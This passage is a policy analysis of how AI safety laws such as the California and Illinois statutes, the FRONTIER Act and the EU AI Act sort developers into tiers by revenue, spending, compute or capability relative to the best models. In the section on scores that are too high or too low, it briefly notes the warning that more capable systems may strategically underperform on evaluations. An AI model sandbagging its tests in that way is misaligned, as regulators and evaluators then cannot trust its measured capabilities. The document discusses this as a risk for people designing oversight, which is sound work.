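Those basic duties fit this kind of developer badly. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, so a laboratory that deploys nothing would not have to publish any reports of this kind. If it used a powerful model internally, for example to design the next one, it would not have to report catastrophic risks from that use, because only large developers have that duty. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model, and the Secretary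 of Commerce could order it to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would have to learn of the risk first, and the laboratory would have no duty to register, publish a safety plan or hire an auditor.

It's hard to see what purpose the large tier's revenue requirement serves. Such a requirement is usually meant to spare companies that can't afford to comply, but a company that has spent $1 billion on development can afford an audit. The requirement would also do little for universities, since any university that could spend that much would have more than $50 million in revenue anyway. It would mainly exempt laboratories funded by investors. One argument for exempting them is that having no customers reduces the harm from misuse by customers, but it doesn't reduce the harm from theft or from accidents inside the laboratory.

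Interest income may also end a laboratory's exemption, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank at 4% interest would earn about $120 million a year. Company accounts normally report interest separately from sales revenue, but US tax rules on gross receipts generally include it. If "gross revenues" includes interest, the laboratory would pass $50 million in about five months without selling anything.

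### What counts as development spending

The FRONTIER Act counts amounts paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which would include researchers' pay and rented chips. The bill apparently excludes the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large. It doesn't specify whether the value of shares given to employees counts, although young laboratories often pay staff partly in shares.

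The definition disregards how a company's accountants treat a cost. A developer that buys $900 million of chips would normally spread the cost over the years it expects to use them, such as $180 million a year for five years. The bill would instead count the part of the $900 million attributable to development when the developer pays or becomes liable for it. Without this rule, two companies with the same chips could fall on different sides of the line because they had assumed different lifetimes for them. An odd side effect is that the purchase no longer counts after 36 months, even if the chips are still training models, while a competitor renting identical chips would keep adding to its total.

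Under the bill, spending on any kind of AI counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a carmaker's research on driver assistance would count once the carmaker had begun training a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead count only work aimed at general models with reasoning or adaptability comparable to that of a typical person. Their approach is closer to what lawmakers worry about, but it requires someone to judge what a research project is for.

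Revenue raises the same problem. The state laws count revenue from every source, so the oil company Aramco, which has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started a training run above 10^26. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which would exclude oil sales. But a company that sells office software with a built-in AI assistant would have to decide how much of each subscription to count as AI revenue.

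### Affiliates and investors

Without a rule about related companies, a developer could put its research in one subsidiary and its sales in another. The state and federal tests therefore add up the figures for a developer and its affiliates. Under the California statute, one company is an affiliate of another if it controls the other, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with no sales would count as large if its parent company had revenue above $500 million.

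Investors are a harder case. In its summary *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors. This would depend on whether the investor has control. If a technology company held most of a laboratory's voting shares, its revenue would probably count toward the total, while the revenue of ten funds with 8% each probably would not. Two equally well-funded laboratories could therefore be in different classes because only one has a controlling investor.

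The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well interpret the definition more broadly, given its purpose, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

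### Staying below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that developers might divide their costs among several companies. They reply that US law has long dealt with this. Courts can look through a sham company to its owners, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators have tests for common control. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt would be obvious.

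This is persuasive for companies under common ownership, but a developer can also move costs to independent ones. A cloud company might pay for the chips in return for the right to sell the finished model. Whether the developer has "incurred" that cost would depend on the contract. A developer can also lower its measured spending for ordinary business reasons, by starting from a model that someone else has released for free.

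Relabelling costs is even simpler. Developers often use the same chips for training and for serving customers, so someone has to divide the cost between the two uses. A developer that spent $1.8 billion on chips over three years would be over the line if it attributed 60% of that ($1.08 billion) to development. If it attributed 55% ($990 million) and had no other development costs, it would be under. A regulator could check the split against records of how the chips were used, but it would need access to those records and people who could interpret them.

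Revenue is easier to audit, but companies also have some discretion over how it is counted. Suppose a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, collects $800 million from customers and keeps 40%. If the developer counts as the seller, its gross revenue is $800 million. If the cloud company counts as the seller, the developer's revenue is only its $480 million share, which is below the threshold in the state laws. Under accounting rules, the answer depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, and the two companies can influence that when they write their contract.

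Developers will probably take this trouble only when the duties are burdensome. The state laws mostly require documents, and few companies near $500 million in revenue would reorganise to avoid writing them. The temptation would be stronger at the FRONTIER Act's upper line. A developer that had spent $10.1 billion could keep outside assessors from examining its internal records by attributing slightly less of that spending to development.

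The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. An official would review them at least every two years, considering inflation, the cost of training and advances in efficiency. Inflation is a reason to raise a threshold fixed in dollars, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it, as it is for a compute threshold. If $500 million over three years became enough to build a model close to the best, Congress would have to pass another law to bring a laboratory spending that amount into the large tier.

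## Capability relative to the best models

A regulator could classify developers by testing their models instead of counting compute or spending. An absolute test measures whether a model can do a specific dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A relative test measures how close a model is to the best models at the time.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends absolute thresholds for dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. It also recommends leaving a margin of safety, because risk estimates are uncertain, and comparing each risk with a baseline to see how much the model adds.

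An absolute threshold stays fixed as the industry advances, so more developers will pass it each year, and it covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. A relative test keeps attention on unfamiliar abilities, but a model can leave the class as other models improve, without becoming less dangerous. A compute cut-off tied to the largest training run has the same strength and weakness.

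The relative gap matters even to someone who cares only whether a model passes an absolute threshold of danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models at hacking. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Once a leader's model passes that threshold, the gap helps estimate roughly when a follower's will.

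### Definitions that refer to the best models

The EU's test is relative, despite its compute threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission's guidelines also require the developer to base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

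This right partly corrects the main fault of a fixed compute threshold. As the best models improve, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, and its developer has a better case for exemption. The rule works less well for very capable models below the threshold, because no presumption applies to them and someone has to establish what they can do. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but Article 51 doesn't specify the tests or set a figure for how close to the best a model must be.

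The Frontier Model Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing* both set a one-year limit, but they differ in which tests count. Under the Forum's *Our mission*, a model can qualify on either general tests or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum uses this definition for membership, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses only general tests, but it also covers whole systems, because the tools and software around a model can add to what it can do.

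### From test scores to an index

Applying either definition requires comparing models over time. A single test can't do this for long, because it stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 tests into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses a statistical method from education, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

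Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a test is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the test scores, not compute or release dates. Models with scores on several tests link those tests, so the method can rank two models that have no test in common.

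The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 points to 59% for one at 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. The steeper slope makes ARC-AGI better at separating models in this range but less useful for comparing models far above or below the range, because nearly all of them score close to 100% or 0%.

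The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on such an index need not be equal steps in ability, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't really the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. A gap of 8 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the leaders took to cover it.

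### From points to months

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. Epoch AI scored them at 151.6 and 159.4, a gap of about 8 points. Another measure of the gap is the time from when a model first reached 151.6 to the release of Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

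Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's recent rate of progress converts it to time. If the best score rises by 16 points a year, a follower 8 points behind is six months behind. If progress slows to 6 points a year, the same gap becomes 16 months, and a rule that covers only those within a year of the leader would drop the follower even though it is still 8 points behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered.

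The gap in points between two models can also change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index with new results. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at 7 points, or three months, and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its data from May 2026, those two models are less than 3 points apart. A law that set its limit in points would therefore have to specify an edition of the index. A limit in months would be less affected, because re-estimating the index doesn't change release dates.

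The May data also allow a rough test of the one-year rule. OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scored 147.3, can stand in for the best model of a year earlier. At least seven developers had a model more than 2.5 points above that: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A regulator could manage a group of this size. But xAI's Grok 4 was only 0.2 points above o3, and its uncertainty interval ran from 144.4 to 154.3, so the index can't show whether it qualified. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months later, scored slightly higher with about 1% of the compute.

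### Why estimates of the gap differ

Most published estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Language-model researcher Sebastian Raschka finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as each open-weight model and counts the days between their releases. He uses one fixed version of an index so that later revisions don't distort the comparison, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity. The table includes these estimates and others from Epoch AI and AISI.

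| Estimate | Date | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, fixed version | 93 days |

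Part of the difference comes from what the tests cover. AISI found that open-weight models were about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and about seven months behind on attacks against simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. One likely reason is that an attack on a network takes many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete 20 steps 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

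The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 tests, open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or may have concentrated on the skills that those tests measure. Either way, a regulator that relied on public tests would think the followers were closer than they are. The difference is especially large for V4-Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's general index and puts it 2.2 months behind, while CAISI's tests, some of which were private, put it about eight months behind.

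The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model according to Raschka, was 64 days behind when it came out, because it matched a version of Claude that was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the average lag over several months will usually be longer than the lag on release day.

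Some estimates come from interested parties. Mozilla advocates open models, and Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed ones. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). These disagreements matter less under a one-year rule, because even the longest estimates don't exceed a year. Under a six-month rule, the choice of test would decide whether the leading open-weight developers were covered.

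### Testing in stages

Capability scores arrive too late for rules about training itself, but staged testing partly solves this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests that better automated tests and measurements taken during training could identify worrying models before anyone pays for a full assessment. A developer could run cheap tests on saved copies of the model during training and bring in experts only if the scores approached a threshold.

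Forecasts can help as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extrapolated OpenAI's future capabilities in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using what OpenAI had told it privately about its plans. A regulator could also classify a developer by its last model and apply the duties to its next one. This would work for established developers, but not for a newcomer whose first strong model is still in training. For newcomers, the regulator would have to use compute or spending as an early filter.

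### Unreleased models

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself. Epoch AI's May data, for example, list Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician without a score. If the best model is hidden, its developer may escape classification, and other developers seem closer to the frontier than they are. The Frontier Model Forum's definition has the second problem by design, since its threshold depends only on widely deployed models.

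Developers can score such models privately, but the results may not fit a public scale. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch AI index, with hundreds of mostly internal tests. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because too few results link those tests to the public data. A law could require developers to run a common set of tests on models they use internally and report the scores in confidence. This would be a reasonable solution for domestic companies, but a regulator would have little power over foreign ones.

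### Scores that are too high or too low

Using private tests to counter tuning may not always help. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI developers compete for test scores and customers. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The simulation is stylised and they use it to generate hypotheses, so the real gap between public and private results is stronger evidence for using private tests.

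Classification also gives developers a reason to score badly. A developer that wants to rebut the EU presumption can make its model look weak by limiting how long the model thinks or which tools it can use. Independent testers can counter this by running the model at its strongest settings. If the model is on sale, they can also compare its scores with its performance for customers, but they can't do this for a model used only inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that more capable systems may themselves underperform strategically.

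Epoch AI's general index depends partly on scores that developers report themselves. *Included benchmarks* lists the hacking test Cybench as one example. Such scores may be acceptable for research, but they would be a weak basis for a legal duty that the same developers want to avoid.

### A lead in one field

A single index can also hide a model's exceptional ability in one field. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on a test of building web interfaces but third on a general index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Building web pages isn't dangerous, but a model could have a similar lead in hacking or biology, especially if its developer had trained it on specialised data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four skill scores instead of one, which would show more of these differences, although a score for a broad skill could still hide a specific dangerous ability.

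Maldonado would have Congress direct CAISI to write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular dangers, and meeting any one of them would be enough. A specialised biology model could then qualify even with a poor general score. Each added threshold would also bring in some developers that pose little risk, so *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility of letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions. The regulator would then need enough experts to judge each case.

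## Whether present size predicts future importance

A regulator that judges a newcomer by its compute or spending, for want of test scores, treats size as a sign of future importance. Laws with level thresholds do the same. They place duties on the developers that are largest now and assume that these are the ones that will matter while the law is in force. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

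1. Building one of the best models takes enormous resources.
2. Those resources change hands slowly.
3. So today's largest developers will build tomorrow's most significant models.

Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that as long as capability comes from ever larger pre-training runs, officials can follow scarce chips and energy to a few companies and use scaling laws to estimate roughly what the next models will be able to do. Caputo suspects that the EU implicitly relies on this. The Commission can designate any new OpenAI model, but that works only while everyone knows which companies to watch.

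Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. If a leading model requires great resources, future leaders will come from among the large developers, so classifying developers by size should miss few of them. But it may also include many developers that never lead.

### Whether the best models need great resources

The first premise holds up well for models that take the lead. Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held an outright lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's data to mid-June 2026. All three are very well funded.

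A company's largest training run is a poor guide to its best model, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and, much less certainly, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out less than six months later and scored 12 points higher with about a sixth of the estimated compute. Epoch AI's older list of large models gives only 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, which shows how uncertain such estimates can be. OpenAI still needed great resources to build GPT-5, including research and experiments that aren't counted in the final run's compute.

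The premise is weaker for models that are close to the best but not at the top. At the end of 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all had models less than a year behind the leader on the index. Epoch AI estimates that training each of these models took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Caputo expected the premise to weaken further as developers ran short of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, at a time when leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Caputo thought many more companies might reach the frontier if progress came from other methods, such as longer reasoning. The number of developers near the frontier has changed only modestly so far. On Epoch AI's index, at least eight developers were within a year of the best model at the end of 2025, and at least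 nine were in June 2026.

### Whether resources change hands slowly

Rising costs support the second premise. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. If the leading run costs $300 million today, the leading run in two years would cost about $1.7 billion at that rate. A developer at the front today that could still spend only $300 million would then be spending about a sixth as much as the leader.

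The shortage of chips also helps the companies that already have them. A few firms own most of the world's AI compute, and since 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. These controls may help explain why no Chinese developer has led the index, but four have still stayed within a year of the leader.

Chips can stay with the same owners while the developers using them change, because developers can rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew large using computing power from cloud companies. Investors can also move money quickly. xAI, founded in 2023, had the largest known training run by February 2025.

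Staff can move even faster. In 2023 the start-up Inflection was one of the few developers to have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its employees, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. A classification based on past training runs would still have placed it among the largest developers.

### A backward test

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of the conclusion. One can rank developers by their largest known training run in a given January, and again by their best index score 18 to 24 months later. A developer at the top of both rankings is a hit, one at the top only for compute is a false alarm, and one at the top only for capability is a miss. If the top group is the same size in both rankings, the number of misses always equals the number of false alarms.

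There is too little public information to fully rank developers as of January 2023. Training Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula applied earlier to DeepSeek's models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about eight times as much, but didn't announce it until March. Anthropic had not yet released a model to the public. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the index, so a list of the largest training runs known in January 2023 would have omitted the developer that later led.

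By January 2024, three developers had known runs of at least 10^25 FLOP, so the table compares the top three. For January 2025 it compares the top five.

| Ranked in | Largest known training runs | Checked in | Highest index scores | Hits | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Google, OpenAI, Inflection | December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 2 of 3 | Anthropic | Inflection |
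| January 2025 | Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Z.ai | June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 4 of 5 | xAI | Z.ai |

Size predicts fairly well here, but the result is fragile. Checking the 2024 list in July 2025 makes xAI the miss instead of Anthropic. The June 2026 data fall two weeks short of 18 months, and the scores of the developers ranked third to seventh are too close to rank reliably. xAI scored 154.3, with an Epoch AI uncertainty interval of about 149 to 161, and Z.ai scored 152.7, with an interval of about 149 to 160.

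The test is also partly circular, because some of the compute figures were themselves based on model performance. Epoch AI inferred the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus from their test scores, and partly did so for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Of the five developers on the 2025 list, only Meta has a figure calculated entirely from the model's size and training data. The result may therefore partly show that developers with good models tend to keep making them.

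Meta is the best evidence that a developer's resources predict something about its future that its present capability does not. At the end of 2024 its best model was well outside the top five on the index, and its Llama 4 models of April 2025 left it further behind. A regulator looking only at test scores might have dismissed Meta then, but a year later it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 and put the company fourth. Meta's large stock of chips probably made this recovery easier, though one case can't establish that.

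A law needs to cover the developers that will be significant, but it doesn't need to predict their exact order. "Significant" here means having a model no more than a year behind the best.

| Developers above 10^25 FLOP in | Within a year of the best later | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024: 3 | At least 8 in December 2025 | Google, OpenAI | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai |
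| January 2025: 11 | At least 9 in June 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

The result for 2024 is much worse. The threshold covered the two developers that later ranked highest but missed six others, although Z.ai passed it later that month with GLM-4. The 2025 result is better mainly because more developers had passed the threshold. Some of these were false alarms, including Inflection and the oil company Aramco, neither of which became a leading developer. ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia were also above the threshold, but the test cannot classify them because their newest models lack comparable scores.

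Based on public information in January 2025, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered none of the nine developers, because the first model known to exceed it appeared the following month. The state laws also cover a company that has begun a training run of that size, so a regulator with inside information might have identified one or two of the nine.

### Turnover among the leaders

The leading model changes often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. The leading company changes less often. Since March 2024 the lead has passed from one company to another at least eight times, but only among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

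Dave and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each held the overall lead at some point between 2023 and 2026. On Epoch AI's index, however, Meta never led, and xAI only drew level with OpenAI once, in July 2025. The index is better evidence because Dave and colleagues give no dates or measure for their list, which they use only to check a setting in their simulation. In both sources, the lead has stayed within a small group.

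Dave and colleagues also measured how often each company improves its best score on a test. The typical interval was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. When rivals of similar strength improve this often, the leader will change frequently even if no newcomer joins them. Frequent changes of leader are therefore weak evidence against the second premise.

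### Catching up and crowding

Followers closing the gap would be better evidence of change. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this in data from LM Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two anonymous answers. The site turns these choices into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64.

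The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues concentrated on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Each time a new model became a developer's highest-rated one, they compared its improvement in each category with the developer's previous gap to the best rival. They included only the 12 developers with at least four such changes, which gave 106 releases. Their equation was:

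improvement = 0.48 × gap + a constant for the developer and category + a constant for the category and quarter

The coefficient of 0.48 means that a gap 10 points wider goes with 4.8 points more improvement. It was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and the result also held in 2025 and 2026 separately. Rating errors can produce part of such a result, because a model whose rating is too low by chance will seem to have both a wide gap and a big improvement afterwards. Raman and colleagues estimated that these errors alone would produce a coefficient of only 0.10 to 0.14.

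The coefficient measures how far a developer moves back towards its usual gap with the leaders at its next release. It doesn't measure the share of the leaders' advantage that followers win back with each release, because the first constant absorbs each developer's usual rate of improvement in a category. Suppose a company is always about 100 points behind in coding and then slips to 120. The coefficient suggests that its next model will gain about 10 points more than usual. That would bring it back towards its normal position, but it could stay 100 points behind indefinitely.

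When Raman and colleagues separated the developer's own weakness from the rival's strength, only the weakness clearly predicted the next model's rating. Developers seem to improve in their weak categories, but there's little sign that a stronger leader makes them improve more. The sample of 12 developers also would not include a company that gave up after two or three models, so the coefficient can't show how likely a newcomer is to reach the top or a challenger is to drop out.

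The evidence on crowding is more relevant. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53%, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Companies releasing several models each could alone have narrowed these gaps, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

Use of AI has also become more evenly spread across developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. They calculated the effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each developer's share of traffic. Four developers count as four if each has a quarter of the traffic, but as barely more than one if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. The effective number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter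 handles only part of the market, so companies that sell mainly through their own apps may still dominate overall use.

Raman and colleagues also suggest why gaps might close. If each extra dollar buys less improvement than the last, a leader gains little from outspending its rivals, while followers can still make cheaper improvements. They prove that gaps shrink to nothing if returns fall towards zero and developers keep improving enough where they are behind. These conditions are strong, and Raman and colleagues note that gaps can persist if investment diverges, as it may when training costs rise 2.4-fold a year.

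On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked developers grew from about 3 points at the end of July 2024 to about 7 points in June 2026. A 7-point gap is about six months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The index and LM Arena measure different things. LM Arena ratings could converge while capability does not, because people there may not notice when one model is better at hard problems.

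LM Arena's ratings have known distortions too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. The 2025 paper also found that the site gave closed models more exposure than open ones, so developers of closed models had more data to tune on. If more companies learned to tune for the site over time, the top of the field would look more crowded than it is.

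### Predicting who stays and who joins

Predicting that current leaders will stay among the leaders is easier than predicting who will join them, and most of the hits in the backward test are predictions that a leader would stay. OpenAI and Google appear in all four lists of its first table. The four hits in the 2025 test are far more than the 0.4 or so expected from picking five developers at random from the 59 in Raman and colleagues' data, but a regulator could have named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in January 2025 without measuring anything.

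A threshold is worse at predicting the future importance of newcomers, because many developers of about the same size go on to very different results. In January 2024, the largest known runs of Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were all close to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a ranking by compute could not have told them apart. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had reached 146.6 on the index and Meta was at 133.0. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, had scored 135.3. At the end of March 2024, a ranking by compute would have placed DeepSeek and Meta below Databricks, a data software company that had just released DBRX, a model trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Databricks wasn't among the nine developers near the frontier in 2026.

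A challenger can also come close to the leader and then fall further behind, as Mistral did. In July 2024 its best model was 2.5 points behind the leader. By May 2025 its Medium 3 model was about 12 points behind, even though Mistral had by then trained a model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold.

To cover DeepSeek in January 2024, a threshold would have had to be below about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 but 81 by 2024. A regulator using a threshold that low would have had to supervise dozens of models to find the few developers that would later matter, and could not have identified those developers from the compute figures.

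## How fast-growing developers come to be classified late

Since present size doesn't show which newcomers will matter, a law based on size can't cover them until they have grown. Coverage is delayed further because the law adds up money over a set period, tests the total only on certain dates and allows time to comply. These delays matter little when a company grows by 10% a year, but if it grows tenfold, they can determine whether the heavier duties take effect before or after its most important model.

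### Where the delay comes from

Classification lag has four main parts. The first is the measuring period, over which a law adds up revenue or spending. The second is the status date, when the total changes a company's class, and the third is the grace period between that date and the start of the company's duties. The fourth is the time it takes to change the threshold if it is in the wrong place.

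| Law | Measuring period | Status date | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None, since all of a model's training compute counts | When the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks to notify the Commission |
| California | Preceding calendar year | 1 January | None |
| Illinois | Preceding calendar year | 1 January | None for the safety framework, 90 days to hire an auditor |
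| FRONTIER Act | Preceding 36 months | First day of each month | 90 days |

The safety framework is the plan for managing catastrophic risk that the US laws require large developers to publish. The Illinois entries are based on the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed in July 2026. The federal sponsors chose the monthly check fairly late. ArcaMax reported that their June draft still used the previous calendar year.

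New laws also give existing companies time to prepare. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would not require frameworks until a year after enactment. This delay occurs only once, when a law is new, so it matters less for developers that appear later.

### An invented developer

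Suppose a start-up earns $20 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028, at $75 million a month. On 1 March 2028 it begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and at the end of June its total spending on AI development reaches $1 billion. It has no affiliates, and all the laws are already in force.

| Step | California's test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a frontier developer | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
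| Passes the financial threshold | About 21 July 2028 | End of June 2028 |
| Becomes a large frontier developer | 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2028 |
| Must have a safety framework | 1 January 2029 | 29 September 2028 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up meets the $50 million revenue condition by the end of January 2028, so its spending determines when it is classified as large. That happens six months earlier than under California's law, but because of the 90-day grace period, its framework is due only three months earlier. Under the federal bill, the framework is due about seven months after the training run starts, compared with about ten under California's law. Dave and colleagues estimate that leading companies improve their best score on a test roughly every three to five months, so ten months is long enough for two or three better models.

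The start-up still has some duties in the meantime. California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them and to publish a short report with each new model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what that report must contain, including the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If the start-up released its model in September 2028, it would not have to tell the public whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

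The federal bill would leave a gap in September too. The start-up would already be large, but its framework wouldn't be due until the 29th, and the only risk assessments the bill requires it to publish are those it conducts under that framework.

The EU's rule would be much faster here. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations knows from the start that it will pass 10^25, so it would have to notify the Commission by about mid-March. A compute threshold has almost no lag for a developer that trains a large enough model, but it doesn't catch developers that never train one.

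California's test does give the start-up plenty of notice. By late July it knows it will be classified as large in January, so it has more than five months to write a framework, even without a formal grace period. Early notice is also one of the criteria for the California Department of Technology's yearly review. But a law could give similar notice without tying it to the calendar, as the FRONTIER Act does with its 90 days.

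The calendar matters more when a company starts selling in the middle of a year. Suppose the start-up has no sales until July 2028 and then earns the same $75 million a month. Its revenue for 2028 is $450 million, just short of the threshold, so it doesn't become large until 1 January 2030, eighteen months after its sales began. A test with the same threshold that looked back twelve months on the first of every month would cover it on 1 February 2029, and would have covered the original start-up on 1 August 2028. That test takes seven months to cover either company, while the calendar-year test takes twelve months for the original start-up and eighteen for the later one, even though they differ only in when they launched.

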